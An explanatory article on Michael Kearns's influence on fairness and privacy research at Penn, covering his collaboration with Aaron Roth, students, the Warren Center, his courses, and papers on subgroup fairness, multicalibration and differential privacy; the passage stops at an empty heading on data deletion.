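# Michael Kearns's influence on fairness and privacy research through students, collaborators and Penn

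## Kearns's group, research centre and courses at Penn

Michael Kearns is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). He works on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs find rules in data instead of following rules written by people. He and his colleague Aaron Roth lead a group that studies how to make such programs protect people's privacy and treat them fairly. Many of the group's former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers now work at other universities and in companies, so Kearns's influence comes through people and institutions as well as papers. That influence is hard to measure because the group's papers usually have several authors and Roth was already an established privacy researcher when he came to Penn.

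Kearns came to fairness and privacy from learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data and how much data and computing time it needs. According to his home page, he completed a Harvard PhD in 1989 under Leslie Valiant, on the computational complexity of machine learning. He worked at AT&T Bell Labs from 1991 to 2001, heading the artificial intelligence department for the last four years, and joined Penn in January 2002. He also worked for years in algorithmic trading, at firms including Lehman Brothers and Bank of America. His statement of research interests still covers machine learning, game theory, social networks and finance, and he has applied tools from these fields to fairness and privacy.

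### Stating a value as a condition

Kearns and Roth explained their method to general readers in *The Ethical Algorithm*, which Oxford University Press published in November 2019. *Ethical Algorithm*, the Cato Institute's review, quotes the book's plan for badly behaved algorithms: "the idea is to fix them from the inside." Kearns and Roth call this ethical algorithm design. A plainer name is the formal-definition approach. Researchers state a social value as a precise mathematical condition, design an algorithm that meets it, then measure how much this reduces accuracy or sets back other goals.

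In *The Ethical Algorithm*, a Carnegie Council talk that shares its title with the book, Kearns (2019) used a mortgage lender to show why anyone would need this. The lender has records of what it knew about each past borrower and whether they repaid. A learning program searches a very large set of candidate models for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on those records, and the lender applies that model to new applicants. Because nobody wrote the model's rule, even the engineer would have to run it to find out whether it turns away creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones.

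In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a 2020 letter to other researchers that condenses their book, Kearns and Roth point out that a minority contributes little to the average error because it is small, so a model that can't fit everyone well fits the majority.

In an invented example, one creditworthy applicant in ten belongs to a minority group. Model A wrongly refuses 30% of the creditworthy people in that group and 5% of the rest, which comes to 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5% of all creditworthy applicants. Model B wrongly refuses 10% of each group, so 10% overall. A program told only to minimise wrong refusals picks Model A. If it must also keep the two groups' rates within five percentage points of each other, it picks Model B, which produces 2.5 more wrong refusals per hundred creditworthy applicants. Repeating the search with looser or tighter limits traces out a curve, the Pareto frontier,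 which shows the best accuracy available at each level of fairness.

Kearns told Akst, who interviewed him for Penn's alumni magazine in 2020, that political leaders, philosophers and other stakeholders should choose the point on the curve between accuracy and fairness, and that computer scientists can then build to it. He added that a lender who refuses to look at the trade-off may do worse on both than necessary. The division of labour is harder to maintain than this suggests, because choosing *which* rate to equalise is already a moral choice. Kearns and Roth concede in their 2020 Brookings policy paper, *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, that the options conflict. If a bank lends to every group at the same rate (a condition known as statistical parity), it generally can't also refuse creditworthy people in every group at the same rate.

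Privacy better illustrates the value of careful definitions. Hospitals that share records often remove names, blur ages and postcodes, and treat the result as anonymous. In his talk, Kearns imagined a 55-year-old neighbour, Rebecca, who he suspects has visited two hospitals. Two blurred records fit her at the first hospital and three at the second, but only one diagnosis appears in both sets, so he learns that she is HIV-positive. Kearns argued that more blurring won't fix the method, because the definition assumes that no other dataset will ever exist.

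He then considered the strongest promise he could think of, that no harm will ever come to you from an analysis that includes your data. This promise is too strong because it would have ruled out the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer. A smoker who took part might have paid higher insurance premiums once insurers learned of the link, even though the researchers would have found it without that smoker's record.

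Differential privacy compares what happens with a person's data to what happens without it. Adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any output by at most a set factor. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and none of them belonged to Kearns's group. The approach of writing formal definitions therefore had its greatest success before Kearns and Roth wrote about it. They don't claim otherwise, and they describe ethical algorithm design as the work of a community of hundreds of researchers.

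Kearns and Roth are also fairly open about what the definitions leave out. In Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024), Kearns said that most people would probably find the fairness conditions in use "necessary, but not sufficient". The conditions compare groups, so a bank can meet them while refusing loans to creditworthy people, as long as it refuses creditworthy people from each group equally often. Kearns and Roth think that researchers have yet to find the right definition of some other values, such as explainability.

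The publisher's description of the book is harsher about regulation than Kearns and Roth are, calling laws, regulations and watchdog groups "woefully inadequate". Kearns told the Carnegie Council audience that he agreed with calls for better laws, and that companies could adopt better algorithms before those laws were passed. In the Brookings paper, he and Roth want regulators to have automated access to companies' models and test them continuously for bias, instead of fining companies after a newspaper uncovers the damage.

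### Colleagues, students and postdocs

Roth was not a student of Kearns. According to his CV, last updated in March 2025, he took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon in 2010 under Avrim Blum, another learning theorist, spent a year at Microsoft Research, and came to Penn as an assistant professor in August 2011. By then he had published about half a dozen papers on differential privacy, the earliest with Blum and Katrina Ligett in 2008. A National Science Foundation grant on the economics of digital privacy, with Roth as principal investigator and Kearns as one of three colleagues, also dates from 2011. On privacy, Roth plausibly influenced Kearns at least as much as Kearns influenced him.

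The dates in Roth's CV show that the other people most important to the group's fairness and privacy work held quite different positions.

| Person | Position at Penn | Years | Adviser or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Wu | Doctoral student | 2012–2017 | Kearns and Roth |
| Jamie Morgenstern | Warren Center postdoctoral fellow | 2015–2017 | Kearns, Roth and Rakesh Vohra |
| Matthew Joseph | Doctoral student | 2015–2020 | Roth |
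| Seth Neel | Doctoral student | 2016–2020 | Kearns and Roth |

Kearns was Joseph's co-author, no doubt a senior one, but not his supervisor. Joseph is easily mistaken for Kearns's student because he wrote four papers with Kearns and Roth between 2016 and 2018, all on fairness. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Matthew Joseph* entry lists Roth as his only adviser, and Kearns doesn't include him in his own list of former group members. Joseph's dissertation was on differential privacy.

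Morgenstern, who never studied at Penn, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon when she first visited Roth in October 2013. She had published with him before her fellowship began.

Kearns and Roth co-advised Neel. Roth's CV lists fifteen papers that he and Neel wrote together. Kearns is also an author of seven, six of which are about fairness. The other eight are about privacy, deleting people's data from trained models, and the statistics of collecting and reusing data. Co-authorship is a crude measure of influence, since an adviser can shape a paper without being an author, but it gives a reason to credit Kearns more confidently with Neel's training in fairness than in privacy.

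Roth lists 18 current and former doctoral students, 12 of whom he advised jointly with Kearns. He now co-advises all six of the current and incoming doctoral students on Kearns's home page. Co-advising can mean anything from weekly meetings to signing a form, so the figure of 12 is better evidence of how far the two groups have merged than of what Kearns taught any particular student.

Kearns also advised Hoda Heidari and Shahin Jabbari, who worked on fairness with both him and Roth but appear only on Kearns's list of students. His earlier doctoral students include Jenn Wortman Vaughan and Sid Suri, and his early postdocs include John Langford and Sham Kakade.

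### The Warren Center

Morgenstern's fellowship came from the Warren Center for Network and Data Sciences, which opened in 2013 with Kearns as founding director and Vohra, who holds posts in economics and engineering, as co-director. Fred Warren, a Penn graduate and venture capitalist, and his wife Robin funded the centre. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, the idea grew out of conversations between Kearns and the couple. The centre had no premises at first, but it had money, particularly for projects that struggled to get funding through the usual channels.

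According to Penn Almanac's *Launching the Warren Center for Network & Data Sciences at Penn*, the centre pays for graduate and postdoctoral fellowships, brings in outside speakers, and connects professors who keep their posts in their own departments. It began with 30 such members, from engineering, business, medicine, law, communication, and arts and sciences, and had about 65 by the time of its *Five-Year Report*.

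The centre's postdoctoral fellowships were probably its most important contribution to the fairness work. A Warren fellow could have several hosts, as Morgenstern did, and so was not tied to one professor's grant. Bo Waggoner, Jieming Mao and Travis Dick later held Warren fellowships hosted jointly by Kearns and Roth. A centre like this can bring in someone new every year or two, which a single research grant rarely allows.

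The five-year report divides the centre's research into five initiatives, most of them far from ethics, such as one on brains and evolution and another on the resilience of networks. The one on fairness and privacy is called "Social Norms for Algorithms". Its stated aim, close to the book's, is to build such norms into algorithms at the level of the code. The eleven key personnel listed are Kearns, Roth, Morgenstern, Joseph, Neel, Wu, Jabbari and Waggoner, along with Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist who builds risk forecasts for courts, and the law professors Tom Baker and Cary Coglianese. The initiative's events included a lecture by Dwork on fairness and privacy, a workshop on unfairness in automated decisions, and a series on the use of AI in government.

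It is unclear how much of this the centre caused. The report credits it with helping to bring the professors together, but such reports are also meant to please donors. Its lists of publications are weak evidence. The list for one of the other initiatives includes a patent from 1998, fifteen years before the centre opened, and none of the eight publications under "Social Norms for Algorithms" has a computer scientist and a lawyer or criminologist as co-authors.

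Roth's CV is more convincing evidence of joint research. It includes a 2018 survey of fairness in criminal risk assessment by Berk, Heidari, Jabbari, Kearns and Roth, and a seven-author 2017 paper on fairness and incentives with Kearns, Morgenstern, Wu and Vohra among others. These are collaborations with a criminologist and an economist, among people whom the centre supported or listed. The CV has no paper with either of the law professors, so the centre seems to have produced more conversation than joint research with them.

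### Networked Life and Ethical Algorithm Design

Kearns's undergraduate course *Networked Life* began in January 2004, nine years before the centre. It had 40 students and no prerequisites in its first week, according to the Daily Pennsylvanian's *Networking class makes Engineering Dept. debut*. Kearns planned to invite the whole class to join his network on Friendster, an early social networking site, and see how far their connections reached by the end of term. The course later became the flagship of Networked and Social Systems Engineering (NETS), an undergraduate degree that Kearns founded, which took its first students in 2011.

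In the sixteenth offering of Kearns's course on networks, described on the web page *Networked Life* (Kearns, 2019), students studied how fads and diseases spread, how strangers reach each other through short chains of acquaintances, and why real networks have a few members with a huge number of links. They compared mathematical models of how networks form, including one in which links appear at random and another in which newcomers prefer to link to members who already have many links. The last part covered game theory, the study of how people act when the result depends on what others do, and included experiments in which people on a network tried to reach agreement.

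Kearns added ethics to his course *Networked Life* late, through the book *The Ethical Algorithm*. In 2018, a year before the book was published, he handed out printed copies and spent the last five classes of term discussing it (Kearns, 2018). In 2019 the book took up the last three lectures.

*Networked Life* has by far the largest audience figure of anything Kearns has taught. In autumn 2012 he offered a short version on Coursera, the online course platform, after six weeks of full-time work on the videos. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Coursera makes Penn courses more accessible* (2012) reported 42,000 sign-ups. Two weeks in, about 20,000 people had watched at least one lecture or tried a quiz. Kearns expected far fewer to finish, but still more that term than had ever taken the course at Penn. He ran the online version for several years and has kept its 26 videos free to use. Judging by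 their titles, all of them are about networks, markets or game theory, so the 42,000 can't be counted as people who learned his approach to fairness and privacy.

Kearns's ethics course began as a plan with Ani Nenkova, another Penn computer scientist, under the title "Science of Data Ethics". The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn’s new CIS course will teach students technical skills* (2018) noted that Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the University of Texas were also teaching or preparing courses on the ethics of computing. Kearns hoped that technical content would set his course apart, because students would learn to design better algorithms as well as discuss how to restrain bad ones. One student told the newspaper that the idea was a mistake, because ethics belonged with the specialists in the School of Arts and Sciences and a mixed course would water down both subjects.

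Kearns piloted the course in 2019, 2020 and 2021. He first offered it formally, now titled *Ethical Algorithm Design*, in spring 2022 and has taught it every spring since. It counts towards the engineering ethics requirement in six programmes: computer science, applied science in computer science, computer engineering, bioengineering, digital media design, and NETS. This gives it a steadier supply of students than an ordinary elective would have. Some engineering students at Penn therefore meet their ethics requirement with a course that Kearns calls "first and foremost a science or engineering course" (*Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 4230/5230*, Kearns 2026).

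Kearns's course pages don't give enrolment figures, but the number of teaching assistants is a rough indication of class size. *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 423/523* had two in 2022 (Kearns, 2022) and five by 2025. One of the 2022 assistants was Ira Globus-Harris, a doctoral student whom Kearns and Roth co-advised.

The spring 2026 schedule begins with an introduction and three lectures on the basics of machine learning, followed by three dates on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Students read ProPublica's analysis and the reply from the company that made COMPAS, and look at the data. Eight dates then cover the science of fair machine learning and eight cover privacy and security, with some dates shared between neighbouring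 topics.

Kearns or Roth co-wrote four of the seven fairness papers on the reading list. Researchers outside the group wrote the other three. Students read one as the standard statement of why fairness definitions conflict, and the other two as rival ways of enforcing a definition, either by correcting a finished model or by building the condition into training. The privacy unit pairs Apple's account of its use of differential privacy with research that criticises it.

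The course schedules generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, for one date, 23 April, at the end of term. The required reading for that date is an essay by Kearns and Roth on how AI is changing mathematical research. The first week's required reading also includes an article by Kearns on responsible AI in the generative era. But most of the term is spent on predictions about loans and reoffending, and on the privacy of datasets, where there are definitions to teach.

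## Fairness research: from fair choices to fair treatment of subgroups

Kearns's group published a formal definition of fairness to individuals in 2016 and, a year later, one that covers very large numbers of overlapping groups.

### Never favouring the worse option

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studied decision-makers who must learn from the results of their own decisions. A lender, for example, can find out whether an applicant would repay a loan only by making it. Learning theorists call this a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Here the options are categories of applicant, and the reward is repayment.

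Under their fairness condition, the algorithm may give one option a higher chance of selection than another only if the first has a higher true expected reward. With high probability, this must hold in every round, including the early ones when there is hardly any data.

The condition becomes restrictive when a lender has to learn which category is best, because a lender who already knew could always pick that category without breaking the rule. A standard bandit algorithm rates little-tried options optimistically, so for a while it may favour a category that is in fact worse.

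The fair algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that almost certainly contains its true average reward. Suppose the intervals are 0.50–0.70 for category A, 0.60–0.80 for B and 0.75–0.90 for C. A and B could both have a true average of 0.65, so the lender must choose them with equal probability. B and C could both average 0.78, so they need equal probabilities too. Each category therefore gets a one-in-three chance, even though the intervals for A and C don't overlap and C is almost certainly better.

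If the true averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the lender earns an average of 0.70 a round, 0.10 less than if it always chose C. More data will narrow the intervals. Once B's interval shrinks to, say, 0.62–0.72, it no longer overlaps C's, and the algorithm permanently drops A and B.

Regret is the reward an algorithm loses compared with always picking the best option. For k options, T rounds and a small permitted chance δ of breaking the fairness rule, Joseph and colleagues proved that total regret is at most a constant times √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)). The k³ comes from the chains of intervals. After t rounds, each option has had about t/k trials, so its interval is roughly √(k/t) wide. A chain of k intervals can be k times as wide, so the worst option in the chain may be about √(k³/t) below the best. That gap becomes small only when t is well above k³. Ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about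 1,000 rounds with 10 options, while algorithms without the fairness rule need about 10.

Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can do much better. They constructed problems with k options whose averages rise in tiny steps from about one third to two thirds, and in which neighbouring options have at least a one-in-four chance of being exactly equal. Telling which of two adjacent values an option has takes on the order of k² trials of that option. Until then, a fair algorithm must choose among all k options at random, so it needs about k³ rounds before it can favour any of them.

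When the lender also has details about each applicant, how much fairness slows learning depends on how those details relate to repayment. If repayment depends on a weighted sum of d facts, the number of rounds needed grows as a polynomial in d. If it depends on meeting every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous default, the number can grow exponentially in d.

The definition doesn't address whether the expected reward is itself a fair measure. If past discrimination has left someone poorer and less likely to repay, the definition still allows the lender to treat them as a worse applicant. It also doesn't require equal lending to different populations.

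The idea of defining fairness person by person came from Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012) proposed that algorithms should treat similar people similarly, assuming a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. It also gave examples of decisions that satisfy statistical parity, with equal rates for each group, but are blatantly unfair to individuals. Its definition of fairness generalises differential privacy, with people in place of databases.

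Joseph and colleagues describe the definition by Dwork's team as the closest to their own. The main difference is that Dwork's team took the measure of similarity as given, so someone still has to design it, which is hard. The Penn paper instead uses expected reward, which the algorithm has to learn.

### Fairness for overlapping groups

Fairness conditions on groups are easier to check because they need no measure of similarity between people. But a program can satisfy them for each broad group while treating people in some combination of those groups very badly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party.

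In a population with equal numbers of blue men, blue women, green men and green women, a program could accept all the blue men and green women and refuse all the blue women and green men. It would accept 50% of each sex and 50% of each colour, so anyone who checked sex and colour separately would find nothing wrong.

To rule this out, the paper's subgroup fairness condition requires that, for every group in a large collection,

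(group's share of the population) × (gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ,

where γ is a limit set in advance. Blue men are a quarter of the population, and their acceptance rate of 100% is 50 percentage points above the overall rate, so they score 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. The program fails for any γ below that. The same formula works for false positive rates, with the share counting only group members whose correct answer is "no".

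Because the measure multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the population, a group that makes up 1% of the population can have an acceptance rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate and still score only 0.005. Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting on statistical grounds, since a dataset may contain too few members of a tiny group to estimate its rate. That is a good reason to doubt the estimate, but the weighting still leaves the group's members unprotected.

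The collection can't include every conceivable group either, because any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the condition to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe, such as combinations of protected attributes. Even then, 18 yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations as the paper counts them.

Checking so many groups one by one is slow, and the paper proves that no shortcut always works. If a group's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the program's decisions. In the example, guessing "accepted" for blue men and "refused" for everyone else is right three times in four, while guessing from sex alone is right only half the time. Finding an unfairly treated group is therefore equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts the decisions better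 than chance.

Learning theorists call this problem weak agnostic learning, "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any of the simple rules is perfect. Kearns had helped develop agnostic learning in a 1994 paper with Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves this problem in every case, even for simple combinations of attributes. But ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data, and the equivalence means that whenever they do, they can also find the unfairly treated group.

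To train a fair program, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses the model that minimises its errors plus a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far. The Auditor searches for the group on which the Learner's models, taken together, most exceed the limit on unfairness, and unfairness to that group adds to the penalty in later rounds. The resulting program picks one of the models at random for each decision.

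Alekh Agarwal and four colleagues, including Kearns's former postdoc John Langford, had already used such a game to enforce fairness for a manageable number of groups. Their version adjusted a separate penalty for each group, which becomes impractical with hundreds of thousands of groups. The Penn paper improved on this by using a learning algorithm to search for the worst-treated group, so nobody has to list them all.

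One version of the Penn algorithm provably gets close to the best fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds if both players can solve their learning problems. The group's experiments used a simpler version, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Each round is faster, but this version is proven to reach the best fair mixture only in the limit.

### What subgroup fairness cost on real data

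In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this simpler version on four datasets, and they presented the results at a 2019 conference. They limited differences in false positive rates, such as the rate at which the program wrongly marks a community as violent.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error from always guessing the commoner answer |
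|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | 49% |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | 50% |

On the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes places in the US, the algorithm cut the worst score from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a group containing a tenth of the population, that would mean reducing a gap of 26 percentage points to less than five. The error rate rose from 12% to 16%, which is a third more mistakes, though Kearns and colleagues call such increases mild. In the 2017 paper's experiment on the same data, removing all the unfairness that the Auditor could find resulted in an error rate of about 21%.

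The loss of accuracy was smaller on other datasets. On the Student data, the algorithm removed all detected unfairness while making about two more errors per hundred predictions. On the Law School data, each further reduction in unfairness lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount.

The study also trained models to be fair only on each attribute separately. These did much worse on subgroup fairness in three of the four datasets, so the blue-and-green problem does occur in practice. In the fourth, Law School, fairness on single attributes was almost enough to produce subgroup fairness as well.

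The Auditor can miss a badly treated group, which would make a model look fairer than it is. To test this, the researchers reduced the protected attributes in Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and checked a grid of 400 groups directly. At first, 61% of the groups scored above 0.02, with false alarms more common in places with many white and few Black residents. By the seventh round the bias had reversed. After about 1,300 rounds, no group scored above 0.0028. This result is reassuring about the Auditor, though the test covered only two attributes.

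On the Adult data, the algorithm had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, although it found useful compromises along the way. The researchers used only simple linear models and measured everything on the training data. The study therefore shows that the trade-off can be reasonable on a given dataset, but not how well the fairness would carry over to new people.

### Multicalibration

In November 2017, the same month as the gerrymandering paper, a team from Stanford and the Weizmann Institute released a closely related idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). Each team describes the other's paper as independent work from the same period. Reingold, a member of the Stanford and Weizmann team, had also co-written *Fairness Through Awareness*.

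Multicalibration starts from calibration. If a program gives some applicants a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of rules can pick out. A bank then can't give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same low score if the data would let it identify those likely to repay.

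Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object to equalising error rates, which the Penn method does. Suppose a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were excellent, but on days when it stayed dry, A had been given an 80% chance of rain and B only 20%. Requiring the forecasts for dry days to match would make them less accurate. Multicalibration, by contrast, barely reduces accuracy, and the team proved that it can be added to an existing predictor. They accept that it doesn't correct for unfair data, and that someone might equalise error rates to make up for past discrimination.

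Both teams also found the link with weak agnostic learning. Kearns's 1994 work makes it plausible that he saw the connection at Penn, but the Stanford team reached it without him. Influence later also ran from Stanford to Penn. Roth's CV lists six papers from 2021 to 2024 with "multicalibration" or "multicalibrated" in the title, two of them with Kearns and one with Reingold.

### Fairness over a sequence of actions

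The group has since extended the Learner–Auditor game to reinforcement learning in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing, Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions, such as sending disaster relief from neighbourhood to neighbourhood, and each action affects what it can do next. The paper lets each neighbourhood belong to many overlapping groups, all of which receive any reward the program earns there.

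The program now maximises the reward of the worst-off group, or maximises the total reward while guaranteeing every group a minimum, rather than aiming for equality. If the best equal division gives each group 5, a policy that maximises the worst-off group's reward gives every group at least 5, so forcing equality can never leave any group better off than this policy does.

A "regulator" now takes the Auditor's role. It finds the group furthest below the minimum and increases the weight on that group's rewards. The Learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new weights. When there are few enough situations to list them all, the Learner can use an algorithm that Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002.

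Eaton and colleagues tried the method on a small artificial network in which new points tend to link to well-connected ones, a model that Kearns also teaches in *Networked Life*. Without a fairness rule, the best policy is to go to a well-connected point and stay there, for a reward of 0.3 per step. When the researchers required an average reward of at least 0.04 for each group, the program met the minimum within a few rounds and spread its visits much more evenly. Raising the minimum narrowed the gap between the groups but reduced the total reward.

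The theory covers exponentially many overlapping groups, but the experiment had only three, and they didn't overlap. The experiment shows that the game can work over a sequence of actions, but it doesn't test the overlapping groups that the title refers to.

### The institution around the algorithm

Researchers using any of these definitions judge a program by its inputs and outputs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this is a category error, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the tools they use. They presented the paper at the same conference as the four-dataset study. They had worked on fair machine learning themselves and thought most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms.

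Their clearest example is a program that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose it wrongly recommends detention for 20% of harmless defendants in each of two racial groups. If a judge overrules half of these recommendations for white defendants and none for Black defendants, the court wrongly detains 10% of harmless white defendants and 20% of harmless Black defendants. The court's error rates then differ by race, even though the program still satisfies its fairness condition.

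Selbst and colleagues also doubt that any formula can capture what fairness means. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a condition on outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. People also disagree about what counts as discrimination and change their minds over time, so anyone who writes one definition into code takes a side in a political argument.

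Kearns and Roth answer, as usual, that people should make the choices and scientists should show them the trade-offs. They took this position in their papers before the criticism appeared. The 2017 paper leaves the choice between accuracy and fairness to "stakeholders or policymakers". In the four-dataset study, Kearns and colleagues add that this choice should depend on the stakes, which are higher in criminal sentencing than in online advertising. Selbst and colleagues agree that mathematics can't settle which of two conflicting definitions of fairness to use.

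That answer works less well for the judge, because the policymakers would be choosing from a curve that describes the program's recommendations, but they care about the court's decisions. Part of the Penn method could still help. The Auditor needs only people's protected attributes, the decisions and, for false positives, the correct answers, so in principle it could examine the judge's final decisions as easily as the program's advice. But the Learner can't retrain a judge, and neither algorithm can determine why an employer fired someone.

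More recent criticism accepts that some simplification is unavoidable. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that institutions simplify too, since each department passes on only what the next one needs. They want designers to look for important details that have been left out, and they apply this approach to the tender for a system that recommends jobs to users of a public employment service. In their view, such a service needs suitable working procedures, a way to complain, and enforced laws as well as a fair algorithm.

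Kearns's teaching has stayed close to the original approach. His spring 2026 course assigns the introduction to the four-dataset study he wrote with Roth, Neel and Wu. The reading list includes nothing by Selbst and colleagues, though it recommends Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about the social harm algorithms cause, as optional reading.

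## Privacy research: from noisy answers to deleting data

Roth brought most of the group's expertise in differential privacy to Penn. But in the 1990s Kearns had already developed a model of learning that turned out to describe what one kind of private algorithm can learn, so the two influenced each other.

### Differential privacy and randomised response

The 2006 definition by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith compares pairs of datasets, S and S′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Ω of possible outputs,

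Pr[M(S) ∈ Ω] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ Ω].

The smaller ε is, the less the output can reveal about any one person. A looser version adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side, which allows rare outputs that break the rule. The ε values of several analyses on the same data add up, so a data holder can set a total limit in advance. Nothing anyone does with the output afterwards weakens the guarantee.

In 1965, before the definition existed, Stanley Warner proposed a survey method that satisfies it. The method, now called randomised response, was meant to encourage honest answers to sensitive questions. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

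The surveyor can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If that share is p, the expected share of recorded yeses is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which is 0.25 + 0.5p. If 40% of the recorded answers are yes, the estimated true share is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%.

The estimate is less precise, however. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone told the truth, so the surveyor needs four to five times as many people for the same precision. A trusted organisation that collected the true answers could get the same ε by adding noise of about one person to the total, which is 0.1 percentage points of the sample.

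Randomised response belongs to the local model, in which people randomise their own data before anyone collects it. In the central model, a trusted organisation collects the true data and adds the noise itself. Companies accept the local model's loss of precision partly because they never hold the true answers, so hackers and courts can't get those answers from them.

### Kearns's statistical queries

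In the standard theory of learning, which Kearns's adviser Valiant developed, an algorithm receives individual labelled examples, such as one patient's age, blood pressure and history of heart attacks. In Kearns's statistical query model, the algorithm can only query statistics about the data, such as the fraction of patients who smoke and have had a heart attack, and the answers may be slightly wrong.

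Kearns designed the statistical query model for noisy data. He proved that any algorithm in this model can be converted into one that works on ordinary examples even when some labels are randomly wrong, a result that *Adversarial Manifold Estimation* (2020) summarises. Because these algorithms need only approximate averages, they can also tolerate noise added for privacy. Roth's adviser Blum showed with Dwork, McSherry and Nissim that any statistical query algorithm can run with differential privacy.

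The connection is even closer in the local model. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues proved in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) that algorithms in the local model and the statistical query model can learn exactly the same classes of rules, with at most a polynomial difference in the amount of data they need.

One half of the proof is fairly easy, because a local algorithm can answer a statistical query privately by asking each person for a randomised response and correcting the average as above. In the other half, a statistical query algorithm must imitate any local algorithm without seeing anyone's data. It proposes a noisy answer at random, then uses a query to estimate how often to accept that proposal. Rough estimates are enough, because differential privacy limits how much any person's data can change the probability of an answer.

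This equivalence turned one of Kearns's negative results into a limit on local privacy. Kearns had proved that statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities, which are rules that label a person by whether they have an odd or even number of the attributes on a secret list. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible lists. Any two lists give the same label to exactly half of all possible combinations of attributes, so the average answer to a query gives almost no information about which list is right.

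Individual examples are much more useful here, since each gives an equation that the list must satisfy, and a few dozen are usually enough to find the list. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found an efficient private algorithm for parities in the central model. Kearns's result implies that in the local model, the data needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

This is some of the clearest evidence of Kearns's influence on privacy research. The five researchers worked at Penn State, Columbia and Ben-Gurion University, so the influence came through his published ideas rather than his group.

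### Asking the same person twice

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also constructed a problem that requires exponentially more people if the surveyor must fix every question in advance. Nobody knew whether going back to people who had already answered helped too. The question matters in practice because a company may be unable to reach the same phone again if it goes offline.

In *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy*, Joseph, Mao and colleagues (2019) compared methods that can question the same person more than once with methods that can adapt their questions but ask each person only once. They proved that any method of the first kind can be converted into one of the second kind that needs roughly k times as many people, where k is the ratio of the summed ε values of one person's separate answers to the true ε for all those answers together. They also constructed problems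 for which no conversion can do much better.

For most published methods k is 1, so going back saves at most a constant factor. But k can be larger when most of someone's answers are pure noise. For example, suppose there are ten rounds, one for each of ten categories. A person says yes with probability 3/4 in the round for her own category and flips a fair coin in the other nine. Each round alone has an ε of ln 2, which adds up to 6.9 over ten rounds. But changing her category would affect only two rounds, so the true total is ln 3, or 1.1, and k is about 6.

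Joseph and colleagues proved that a simple test with all its questions fixed in advance is as good as any, up to a constant factor, for a large class of problems in which the surveyor only has to decide between two hypotheses about a population. But a follow-up paper, *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019), found problems where questioning the same people again requires exponentially less data.

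Kearns plausibly had an indirect influence on the 2019 interactivity paper, though he was not a co-author. Neel and Mao had both worked under him, and the paper's questions grew partly out of work on his model.

### Deleting a person's data

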